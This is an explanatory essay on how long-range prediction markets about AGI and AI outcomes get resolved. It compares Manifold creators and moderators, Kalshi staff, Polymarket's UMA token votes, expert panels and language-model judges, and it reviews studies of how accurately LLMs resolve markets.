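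Many traders disliked the idea. Some said that plenty of people would fail such a test if the examiners suspected them of being machines. Others said that the first AGI would come from companies trying to stop their models from deceiving people, so the market would settle a year or two late. Several had bet NO because RemNi's definition seemed to demand more than any Turing test. One trader complained that mirroring would drop the best part of the question, "learn quickly, and learn from experience".

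The second proposal used the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Reeves suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could do everything a person hired to work entirely online does, including joining video calls, sending emails and writing code, at least as well as people. This proposal was more popular, but one trader objected that an AI might replace a programmer on a particular project without being able to learn quickly. Another replied that most remote jobs would almost certainly require that ability.

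A trader called Primer preferred to void every market in the series and start again with clearer rules. Opponents pointed out that voiding would take back profits that people had made years earlier. Primer also asked for moderators who held no shares in these markets, since traders were already betting on which definition would win.

Reeves had bet heavily on NO for AGI in the next few years and disclosed this several times. An AI would probably find the remote-worker standard harder to meet than the Turing test, so choosing it would help NO holders. Reeves described an "ironic bias" towards the Turing test as a way of avoiding any accusation of self-interest. The disclosure let traders discount Reeves's arguments, but it could not make the choice neutral. Reeves also said everyone agreed that passing a demanding Turing test was necessary for YES, although several traders in the discussion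 had called such a test useless.

On November 2, 2025, another moderator, Stralor, ruled that the markets in the series would use Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* as their baseline. If that market settles NO for the year in question and every earlier year, RemNi's market settles NO too. If it settles YES for one of those years, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding.

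A YES in the baseline market is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a YES in RemNi's markets. This answered the main objection to the remote-worker standard, because the moderators can still refuse to settle YES if an AI does the work but cannot learn from experience. It also makes the series more likely to trigger late than early, because the moderators would review a mistaken YES in the baseline market, while a mistaken NO would carry over to RemNi's markets without review.

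Reeves had created the baseline market and was betting in it. Its definition was still unfinished in October 2025, and the description included a warning not to trade. Reeves had at one point proposed a test that employers should generally prefer the AI to a human, setting aside law, ethics and public relations. At another, Reeves proposed using the levels of performance in a Google DeepMind paper, but did not choose a level. Reeves promised to explain the reasoning and to hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. Even so, the baseline market, with 40 traders and about M7,200 of trading, now governed a series in which people had staked far more.

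The market for AGI before 2026 traded at 1.1% in the November after the ruling, when it could settle YES only if Reeves's market settled on 2025 or earlier as the date AGI arrived. The later markets remained active. AGI before 2029 traded at 29% in April 2026, and AGI before 2028 traded at 15% in May. One trader said the price of the 2027 market had fallen earlier because RemNi left and people expected moderators to be more conservative than the creator. If so, the market's probability of AGI fell without any change in what traders expected of AI.

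Another creator tried to avoid defining AGI by holding a poll each January on whether it had existed in the previous year. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* settles when more than half of respondents say yes. The outcome therefore follows whatever people come to mean by AGI, but it depends just as heavily on the creator being there to run the poll. When the creator took a break from the site, a trader had to ask where the 2024 poll was.

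### A company's announcement

Announcements are much easier to check than abilities. A Polymarket contract, whose rules appear in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), pays YES if OpenAI or someone officially speaking for it "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the end of 2026. Nobody needs to define AGI or test a system to settle the contract. The price on June 3, 2026 was 12%, after about $78,000 of trading.

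A market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI in a given year could resolve "yes" too early. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the company might announce AGI to promote its technology, and that such a market therefore probably overestimates the chance of real AGI from OpenAI that year. A company can also have reasons not to announce AGI, such as avoiding regulation or hiding its progress from rivals.

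The condition also would not be met if a different company built AGI first. Forrester's 2026 verdict that OpenAI's Astra met its definition of AGI would not count either, because Forrester does not represent OpenAI. The price is best read as a forecast of what OpenAI will say publicly.

Even this contract requires some judgement. An executive might say in an interview that OpenAI has "basically" built AGI, or an engineer might post the claim on social media. The rules name official information from OpenAI as the main source and also allow a consensus of credible reporting, but they don't explain what happens if the two conflict. Partly because of this, ClearMarket, which compares the rules of different markets, gave the contract a C for clarity.

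Other versions have the same problem but rely on governments' statements. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) concerned declarations that AGI had been achieved within a government's own country by July 31, 2026. A government may be slower than a company to make such a claim, but it has its own reasons to boast or stay silent.

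### A composite score

The 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and scores AI systems out of 100%. The score gives equal weight to ten kinds of mental ability, including mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* sets the threshold at a score above 95% and lists events that might come first, such as US unemployment exceeding 10%.

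Each of the ten equally weighted categories is worth ten percentage points. A system with full marks in nine and half marks in the tenth scores exactly 95%, which is not enough. A system that could not store new long-term memories could score at most 90%. Because one persistent weakness can delay the trigger, it is likely to be a late indicator of when AI transforms science or the economy.

For someone interested in jobs, the score might still reach the named level too early. It leaves out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation. Raters could also disagree about a borderline system, because the proposal describes tasks that people can assess by hand instead of fixing a set of questions. One careful rater might arrive at 94% and another at 96%. The market accepts a score from Hendrycks and colleagues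 or from a third party using comparable methods.

The system also has to be available to outside customers, and somebody has to announce its score within six months of release. A score of 97% announced after seven months would not count, and the condition would remain unmet until another system qualified.

In a companion market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a trader asked whether "by" included the year itself. The creator answered that it meant "before", so a release on July 1, 2027 would settle 2027 as NO and 2028 as YES.

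In both markets, AGI counts as arriving when the system is released, even if its score is announced later. Suppose a company releases a system in January, US unemployment passes 10% in March, and the system's score of 96% is announced in May. In March, the creator might settle the unemployment answer as YES because no system had yet been shown to qualify as AGI. The May score would show that AGI had come first and the answer was NO. To be safe, the creator has to wait up to six months after each event before settling its answer.

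## Subjective criteria and the charge that traders bet on the judge

Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, somebody would still have to judge whether its arrival had gone well. Critics of prediction markets object that on such questions traders end up forecasting what the judge will decide. A LessWrong user who works in finance made this objection in 2022, after a Manifold market on one of the forum's events went wrong.

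### The button that didn't count

On Petrov Day, September 26, LessWrong commemorates Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 2022 the site's front page had a red button that would take the page down and that nobody was supposed to press. Only users with a high enough reputation score could press it, and the required score fell during the day. Traders on a Manifold market bet on what percentage of the day would pass before someone used the button to take down the page, and the market was due to settle at that percentage.

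The page went down 2 hours and 55 minutes into the 24-hour event, or 12% of the way through. A programming error had let a user with a score of zero press the button, so the staff restored the page and continued the event. The market's creator decided that this takedown didn't count and left the market open. Someone with a valid score pressed the button the next afternoon, about 90% of the way through.

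The critic describes a newcomer who finds the page down, sees the market at about 20% and bets on a lower figure. A NO share at that price costs 0.80. It would have paid 0.88 if the first takedown counted and 0.10 if only the second did. Either ruling was defensible, so the newcomer could be right about the page and still lose 0.70 a share. The creator eventually voided the market.

### The argument

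The critic's argument has four steps:

1. Shares pay according to the settlement. A trader who forecasts the event correctly but the settlement wrongly loses.
2. Rules leave some cases unclear. In those cases the settlement depends on how the resolver reads the words and what the resolver already believes.
3. Traders with enough at stake will therefore study the resolver. In the market on Russian chemical weapons, the critic expected a hedge fund choosing between 5% and 10% to research the creator's sympathies.
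4. Prices reflect what traders know, so the price carries information about the resolver. Anyone who reads it purely as a forecast of the event is misled.

The first step is true of every prediction market. How much the rest matters depends on how often unclear cases arise:

price = P(clear YES) + P(unclear) × P(resolver says YES, given an unclear case)

If a clear YES has a 10% chance and an unclear case has a 4% chance, the price must be between 0.10 and 0.14, however traders expect the resolver to rule on an unclear case. If an unclear case has a 40% chance instead, the price could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

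Traders do study resolvers. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they discussed how the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano would read the terms. Yudkowsky had written about the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, which left unclear whether a new model would count if it solved the latest contest's problems afterwards, without having seen them before. Knowing how good AI was at mathematics would not answer that. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from about 80% to 5% for a 2026 contest question about an "AI-created song", depending on whether the judges would count songs that people wrote and AI sang, or songs with a few AI-generated loops.

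*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, the critic's follow-up from August 2024, describes a real-money market on Polymarket about whether Nicolás Maduro would win Venezuela's presidential election. The rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. After the vote on July 28, Maduro's government announced that he had won, and the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost. Maduro's price was 84% at one point and 57% on August 5. The next day the market settled for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. People had bet $6.15 million on it.

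Venezuelans had already voted, and the critic thought nobody seriously believed Maduro had won fairly. The price was therefore mostly a forecast of Polymarket's ruling. The critic would probably have ruled for Maduro because of the phrase about the primary source, and Metaculus settled its own question that way.

Losses on such markets are weak evidence of a trader's skill. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a contract on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not meet its terms. The contract then settled YES, and one statistical test classed the people who had bought NO as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public facts. According to the paper, there is no known way to separate skill at forecasting events from skill at forecasting how a contract's terms will be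 interpreted, and the distinction may not be meaningful.

### What a forecast of the judge is worth

Forecasting a competent judge is close to forecasting the truth. Suppose a resolver reaches the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. If the event has probability p, the market settles YES with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

An event with a 30% chance should then trade at 0.34, and at 0.50 if its chance rises to 50%. The price still moves in the right direction, by four-fifths of the change in probability, and anyone who knows the error rate can work back to p. Readers can also correct for a resolver who leans towards one answer if they know how strongly the resolver leans.

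A commenter on the follow-up argued that traders can cope with disputes in 5% of markets. Someone with positions in 10,000 markets would face 500 strange rulings, but would win about as many as they lost. The critic compared such a market to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Investors could find a fair price for it, but if the price fell by 10%, they wouldn't know whether Google had received bad news or its chief executive was losing his hair. The commenter replied that this would be easy to check.

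The commenter has a good answer for traders who spread their bets, but someone who consults one market about one question gets no benefit from the other 9,999. The critic also pointed out that ambiguity is most likely on controversial events, where people most need a trusted figure. Examples include a disputed election and a claim to have built safe superintelligence.

### When precise rules miss the question

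Tighter rules, the obvious remedy, can stop matching the question people want answered. In February 2022, Kalshi filed a contract called "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Kalshi's *SDEBT*, which contains the rules, defined "broad-based" forgiveness in detail. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, a scheme could include any of a dozen restrictions and still qualify, and the rules listed actual bills that would or would not count. The forgiveness also had to come through an act of Congress or an executive order.

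On August 24, President Biden announced debt relief without a new law or executive order. Kalshi e-mailed traders that relief granted this way, such as through a presidential memo, would not count, and that if nothing else happened, the market would stay open until January 2023 and settle NO. It apologised for the confusion. A trader could have studied the definition of "broad-based" closely and still lost money because of the clause about executive orders.

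The headline question was also less simple than it looked. A resolver who had followed the spirit of the question in August 2022 would have paid YES holders, but the Supreme Court struck down the plan in June 2023, before it had cancelled any debt.

*Augur* (2015), the design paper for a blockchain prediction market, describes an earlier and clearer case. The exchange TradeSports had a contract on a missile launch. The launch took place, but TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it.

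More detail in a contract does not reliably prevent disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) compares 1,634 disputed Polymarket markets with 6,520 similar undisputed ones. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty. Contracts with at least one clause about an edge case, such as a postponement or tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those with none. Among contracts with such clauses, however, those that covered edge cases more fully had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that creators add these clauses when they expect trouble. These correlations cannot show that a clearer rule would have prevented any particular dispute.

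### Questions without an objective test

Many important questions have no good objective version. The critic conceded that a market on Google's impact on society might be more useful than one on its profits, but impact is much harder to define. If creators could ask only about things with an official source, there would be few markets on whether AI had gone well.

A Manifold employee replied to the original post, arguing that some questions can exist only if their creators are allowed to judge them. Traders learn which creators are careful, and two people can ask the same question under different standards and get different prices. On this view, a price that partly reflects the creator is acceptable as long as everyone knows it does. Other commenters noted that Metaculus reviews its questions in advance and still has ambiguous ones, and that equally strict standards would deter many people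 from asking questions.

Traders can also ask how the resolver would handle a particular case. One commenter had usually found this more profitable than guessing the resolver's view. But the answer is public, so a trader who can predict it may earn more by not asking. The same commenter sometimes bet first, asked the question and then bet again after the reply.

Asking the creator works only if they are still around to answer, and RemNi was not. Traders also have to think of the case beforehand, and few would have asked about a bug that let a user with no reputation take down LessWrong.

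### Yudkowsky's "okay outcome" market

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, created one of the most subjective markets on Manifold. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason for that outcome will be. They had traded M360,000 on it by September 2025, and it closes in 2200.

An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value humanity could have attained had AI gone as well as possible, and if people alive today don't die or suffer some other awful fate. The standard for the best case is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody can measure that maximum, and people with different values would disagree about what it includes. Yudkowsky has called the 20% cut-off arbitrary and personal. Critics objected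 that a flourishing civilisation across hundreds of galaxies could count as a failure under it.

The answers include fifteen lettered stories. These were the leading answers in September 2025:

| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| J. Training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being kind simply works | 16% |
| K. A new and much safer kind of AI overtakes deep learning | 14% |
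| M. AI does the research needed to make AI safe | 12% |
| Something wonderful that none of the other answers describes well | 12% |
| I. Progress is slow enough for people to solve each problem in time | 9% |

As in other conditional markets, these prices apply only to futures that meet the condition, here an okay outcome.

The answers also overlap. Imagine that AI progress is slow, models trained to be kind really are kind, and those models do most of the later safety research. J, M and I would all be partly right. In a comment on Manifold, a user quoted the rule from the market that inspired this one. It settles on the answer that seems closest to the explanation, or possibly on a mix if several reasons contributed. Even a trader who had foreseen this future perfectly would not know what a J share would pay:

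| Yudkowsky's ruling | J share pays | Result for a buyer at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| J was the main reason | 1 | +0.84 |
| M was the main reason | 0 | −0.16 |
| J, M and I contributed equally | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| The outcome reached only 15% of the possible value | Refund, if someone voids the market | 0 |

The meaning of the "something wonderful" answer may also change if Yudkowsky adds other answers. Suppose a trader buys it at 0.12, and half of that probability comes from futures saved by an international treaty. If a new answer covers such a treaty, the trader's share is worth only 0.06, although nothing about the future has changed. Clarifications can have the same effect. In July 2025, Yudkowsky ruled that answer E, in which an AI's strange motives happen to produce a good future, would not cover success through careful safety work.

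Traders could easily move the prices. One commenter saw on Manifold's interface that spending M3 would raise an answer from 0% to 10%, enough for fourth place. Another trader complained that the market had become "insanely erratic" within a week. One answer reached 80% after a user called Krantz, who had strong beliefs about it, bought heavily. Krantz said that the main purpose of betting in such markets was to convey information to people who influence research. A joke answer about how people can make an outcome seem more likely by dividing it into many stories traded at 3%, higher than several of the serious answers.

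One trader called the market a "Keynesian beauty contest", after the economist John Maynard Keynes' comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which entrants win by choosing the faces that other entrants will choose. Another was puzzled by this, because they thought Yudkowsky would settle the market after AGI arrived. A trader who holds a share to the end is betting on how Yudkowsky, or a successor, will explain a future that has met Yudkowsky's standard. A trader who plans to sell within a few years is betting mainly on what other Manifold users will find plausible by then. Neither has much reason to work out whether J is technically more likely than M.

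The market may still be useful as a list of hopes. It has led people to compare the stories in detail, and a large gap between two answers shows that a few hundred interested people took one more seriously than the other. Readers can learn almost nothing from a difference of two or three points.

### How often AI questions go wrong

Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher who has created many Manifold markets, guessed in August 2024 that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift Pfau's own probability by more than 10%. Most questions about AI benchmarks, for example, did not specify whether a model could search the web or take a majority vote among several attempts.

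These figures did not come from a sample of questions. Pfau had reported a few days earlier that, of the three Manifold questions with Pfau's largest investments, two depended heavily on unspecified details and the third had become clear only after a request in the comments. Pfau thought halving the rate of ambiguity would be easy but reducing it to 5% would be hard.

Estimates for markets in general are much lower. Pfau put the share of contentious Polymarket markets below 5%, and another commenter estimated 0.3% to 1%, based on perhaps three to ten ambiguous settlements a year among more than 1,000 markets. Mahrous later found formal disputes in 0.31% of the 529,408 markets with usable records, but those markets accounted for 8.6% of the money traded.

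Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). They estimated 4% for questions written by their own AI system, because an expert who checked 100 of them thought three should be annulled. In all three cases the necessary data were unavailable, once because of a US government shutdown. An annulment rate therefore includes some questions that failed through bad luck, and it leaves out questions that a resolver answered wrongly.

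Pfau's guesses and the Polymarket count can both be about right, because a question may be unclear for years without causing a dispute if the awkward case never arises or nobody cares enough to object. None of these figures measures how many AI questions resolvers have settled wrongly, but long-range questions about AI have the features associated with disputes. Mahrous found a dispute rate of 0.08% for Polymarket markets that settled from a blockchain price feed, 0.66% for those that relied on their description alone and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source.

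### Which kinds of subjectivity do most harm

Disputed facts do the least harm if the resolver is fair, because there is a true answer and new evidence may reveal it. The price can still be close to the probability of the event, as in the chemical-weapons market.

Vague terms probably spoil more AI markets than anything else, but they are often easy to fix. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a version of Claude Opus 4.6 would be the "top-ranked" AI model on April 30, 2026. The rules didn't specify whose ranking counted, and rankings from different organisations can disagree on the same day, so Kalshi could decide the answer by choosing one. Later versions of the contract fixed this by specifying the LMArena leaderboard.

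Contested values are worse because no extra wording or evidence will produce agreement. If people disagree about what makes a future good, a resolver can't be right 90% of the time, because there is no correct answer, and readers can't work back from the price to a probability. The best a creator can do is name the judge in the question, as in "Will Yudkowsky consider the outcome okay?" The price is then explicitly a forecast of one person's opinion, and readers can decide how much that opinion matters to them.

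Subjective criteria do the most damage when the resolver also trades. Traders can learn other resolvers' leanings and allow for them, but a trading resolver can change sides with the price. In an unclear case, the resolver can buy YES at 0.30, rule YES and gain 0.70 a share, or do the same with NO if YES costs 0.70. Other traders can't protect themselves by adjusting the price they accept, and the vaguer the criteria, the harder it is for them to prove that the ruling was dishonest.

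## Who decides: creators, staff, token holders, panels and language models

Manifold lets creators trade in markets that they settle themselves. Kalshi leaves settlement to its staff, Polymarket sends disputes to the owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and other markets rely on polls or panels. Some people now propose language models instead. For a question that may not fall due until 2045, these resolvers differ a great deal:

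| Resolver | What it has to go on | What it may gain | Who can overrule it | Available in 2045? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold creator | The intention behind the question | Profit on shares | Moderators, if the ruling is plainly wrong | Often not |
| Kalshi staff | Written rules and a named source | Fewer complaints | In principle, a regulator or court | If the exchange survives |
| UMA token holders | Public evidence and each other's arguments | Profit on shares, and other voters' tokens | Nobody, though Polymarket has refunded traders | If the token keeps its value |
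| Named panel | Expert knowledge | Reputation, or an employer's favour | Whoever the rules name | Some members |
| Model fixed at the start | Whatever evidence it can find | Nothing itself, but its maker may gain | Whoever the rules name | If someone keeps a copy |
| Model chosen later | The same, with more ability to interpret it | As above | Whoever the rules name | Yes, but nobody can test it today |

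### Creators and moderators on Manifold

Manifold expects creators to clarify vague rules and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. If a creator doesn't settle a market, the site's undated guidelines for moderators set out what happens next:

1. If the outcome is obvious, a moderator may settle the market at once, provided the creator has not bet, commented or created a market in the past two weeks. An active creator gets a reminder and one day to respond.
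2. If the closing date has passed and the outcome is still unclear, a moderator can reopen the market.
3. If something has happened that may meet the criteria but their meaning is unclear, moderators try to reach the creator. They may wait a couple of months.
4. If that fails, three moderators can settle the market, but only if all three agree. Otherwise they void it.

Moderators can also correct a settlement that everyone agrees is wrong, but they leave a poor ruling alone if the creator can defend it. Manifold tells moderators to give a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time a creator profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling, unless the fraud is very obvious. After a second offence, moderators void or correct the market and report the creator, who may be fined or banned.

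That policy deters people who plan to keep creating markets. It offers weaker protection in a market that runs for twenty years, because its creator may need only one dishonest ruling to go unpunished.

A more common problem is that the creator leaves, as RemNi did. If one creator in ten left each year, 35% would remain after ten years and 7% after twenty-five. Moderators would then have the written rules without knowing what the creator intended. Manifold allows them to void abandoned markets that have vague criteria, so traders in a long-range market have to allow for a refund as well as YES and NO.

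### Kalshi's staff

Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). A spokesperson said the company avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario.

Kalshi ran a contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled by the figure a major news source published. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that the *New York Times* published one figure within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first figure, so traders who had correctly forecast the final audience lost.

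An exchange that pays winners from losers' stakes usually has little reason to prefer one side. If its staff leave, their successors can still settle its markets by following the written rules. But those rules work best when they can refer to an official figure or announcement, and many questions about AI have neither.

### Polymarket's proposals, challenges and votes

Polymarket uses UMA's system for most questions that a data feed cannot answer:

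1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. Polymarket's documentation says that anyone may do this, although Nechepurenko notes that a newer version of the system can restrict proposals to approved users.
2. Others have two hours to challenge the answer by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
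3. A challenge leads to a second proposal and another two-hour period.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per token.
5. The voters can back the proposer or the challenger, decide that the proposal came too early, or split the payout 50-50. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to those on the winning side.

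The winner of a challenge recovers their own bond and receives half of the loser's. With $750 bonds, a challenger stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so someone with no shares in the market needs at least a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. For a trader with 10,000 shares that are about to become worthless, even a 7% chance is enough, because winning would bring in another $10,000.

Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous year. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied were to proposals made before the time specified in the rules.

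Polymarket can also publish a clarification after trading has begun, provided it does not change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications. They strongly influence votes because token holders are rewarded for siding with the majority, so each voter looks for the answer that others are likely to choose. That is often the true answer, but a statement from Polymarket is even easier to agree on.

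### The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin

In 2026 Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, but did not announce the sale until June 1. More than $60 million had been traded in the market, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026).

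YES holders argued that the market was about the sale and that Strategy's filing proved it had happened in time. NO holders argued that nobody had confirmed a sale before the deadline. On June 1, Polymarket added a note that later confirmation did not count.

Two proposals to settle the question as NO drew challenges, so it went to a vote of UMA's token holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed NO on June 3. One trader claimed to have lost $500,000. Another had bought 49,696 YES shares for about $35,000 and would have received nearly $50,000 if YES had won.

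This lopsided result is weaker evidence for NO than it would be if the voters had reached their views independently. They had all seen Polymarket's note, and anyone who defied it risked losing tokens. One trader complained that voters had to ratify the outcome even if they thought it ridiculous.

The Manifold markets that use Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI avoid this dispute because they date AGI from its release, even if the score comes later.

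### When voters hold shares

UMA's token holders can vote on markets in which they have bets. Devor examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket markets that UMA votes had settled. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet, and all of these voters chose the answer that would pay them. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found at least one financially interested voter in only roughly a fifth of disputes. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the investigation also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts.

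Voters whose votes matched their bets were not necessarily dishonest, since someone who believes that YES is correct has good reason both to buy YES and to vote for it. One voter, known as Scout, openly defended betting on disputes he helped to settle, according to an article on Webull.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any results. That is plausible for small voters. Suppose a voter holds shares that would pay $5,000 if the wrong answer won, and would lose $100 in tokens for voting with the minority. Voting dishonestly is worth $50 on average if the vote has a 1% chance of being decisive, which is less than the penalty, but $1,000 if the chance is 20%.

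Large holders are therefore the main concern. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralized prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

A large holder can also influence other voters before votes are counted. In a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, someone with about 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they supported YES. The price of YES rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken, dozens of voters switched, and the market settled NO.

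Supporters of UMA argue that corrupt voting would reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker could gain from a particular market and does not compensate the cheated traders. They propose letting anyone who puts up a bond take a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of those who voted wrongly, though someone would still have to choose the reviewer.

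In May 2026 a UMA token cost $0.51, 98% less than at its peak, and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. If the price keeps falling, buying enough votes to corrupt a decision will cost less, and the penalties will be smaller. Polymarket's newer American platform does not use UMA. A market that names UMA as its resolver in 2045 therefore depends on a token that may be worthless by then.

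### Polls and panels

A poll requires no special knowledge from the creator, and a large one is hard for any single voter to control. But if traders can vote, a poll has the same conflict of interest as UMA, without UMA's penalties. A random sample of people outside the market would avoid that conflict, but many of them would know little about the question.

Experts know more, but financial markets have had trouble with expert panels too. Credit default swaps pay out if a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees drawn from major market participants vote on whether it has. The political economist Andrew Hall notes in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that critics complain about the committees' secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

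A creator who wants a panel to decide a distant question can name specific people or the holders of particular posts. Suppose a creator names five people in 2026, each with an independent 60% chance of being alive, willing and free of conflicts in 2045. The chance that at least three can serve is 68%, but the chance that all five can is only 8%. Naming a post, such as the head of a scientific society, avoids depending on particular people, but it works only if the society still exists and still represents the field.

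The creator can instead give a rule for choosing panel members later. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor gives each side a seat, but a market with hundreds of traders has no obvious pair of representatives. A broader rule, such as "five leading AI researchers", requires someone to decide who counts as leading. That choice could determine how a market on AI risk resolves, because safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers may answer the question very differently. By 2045, many of the best-qualified people may work for the companies they would be judging.

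### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Hall suggests settling questions with a language model that the creator selects before trading opens. The creator would specify the exact version of the model, the prompt and the sources it may consult, and record them on a blockchain so that nobody could change them later. Traders could inspect all of this before they bet. When the question fell due, the model's answer would determine the payout.

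The model would own no shares and could not be bribed. It would make mistakes, but Hall argues that traders could learn how it tends to decide and allow for that in the price. Hall accepts that someone could plant false stories in the sources it uses, or try to influence a model's training data well in advance. He recommends testing the idea on small markets first. The essay comes from the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, and Hall advises companies in the field.

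Being able to inspect a language model judge also helps attackers. Someone with the same model and prompt could privately test hundreds of false articles and publish only the one that changes the verdict. Human judges can be fooled too, but an attacker can't test articles on an exact copy of them first.

Language models agree fairly well with UMA on questions already in dispute. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions and let them search for information available before the vote. The best model matched UMA's final answer 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, whose answers can be wrong. In 2025, for example, UMA's voters settled a $7 million market as if Ukraine had agreed to a US mineral deal, although it had not. A model that correctly answered NO would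 be marked wrong.

The models were much worse at predicting which questions would cause disputes. Given only the rules and dates, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is discouraging for another proposal, mentioned in *Mantic Monday*, to have language models write long lists of edge cases into the rules.

### A test of three models working together

A group of models might catch errors that one model would miss. Kota (2026) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi markets that closed after May 1, 2025. Kalshi had settled 59% of them NO. The questions came from 16 categories, and most were about politics, sport or entertainment.

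Kota used DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model. For each question, all three received as evidence the same set of up to ten articles, published no later than a day after the market settled. Each model had to answer YES or NO and rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

In one design, the models answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model received the others' answers and reasoning, without names, and could revise its answer before voting.

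| Design | Agreed with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

The best group design beat the best single model by about 12 questions. The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

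Changed answers cannot explain the drop of about seven percentage points after discussion, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two. The models in the discussion design must already have been doing worse before they saw each other's reasoning, possibly because Kota gave them different prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether discussion itself is harmful.

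Kota gives examples of several kinds of error without counting how often each occurred:

- **Missing evidence.** None of the articles mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models wrongly answered NO.
- **Confusion about time.** On whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level, the models had only old forecasts. They treated the lack of later figures as evidence that it had not.
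- **Invention.** The question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model decided that it concerned a performer called Star.
- **Shared bias.** The articles implied that a budget bill would cut Medicaid by more than the required $800 billion. All three models answered NO because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

All three models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and better ones should avoid some of these mistakes. A stronger model still can't read an article the search failed to find, but it could recognise that something was missing. Kota's system did not let models give that as an answer, and Kota recommends adding the option.

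Accuracy also varied by subject. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. It was right on six of the ten questions about science and technology, the category closest to markets on advanced AI, but ten questions are too few to show much.

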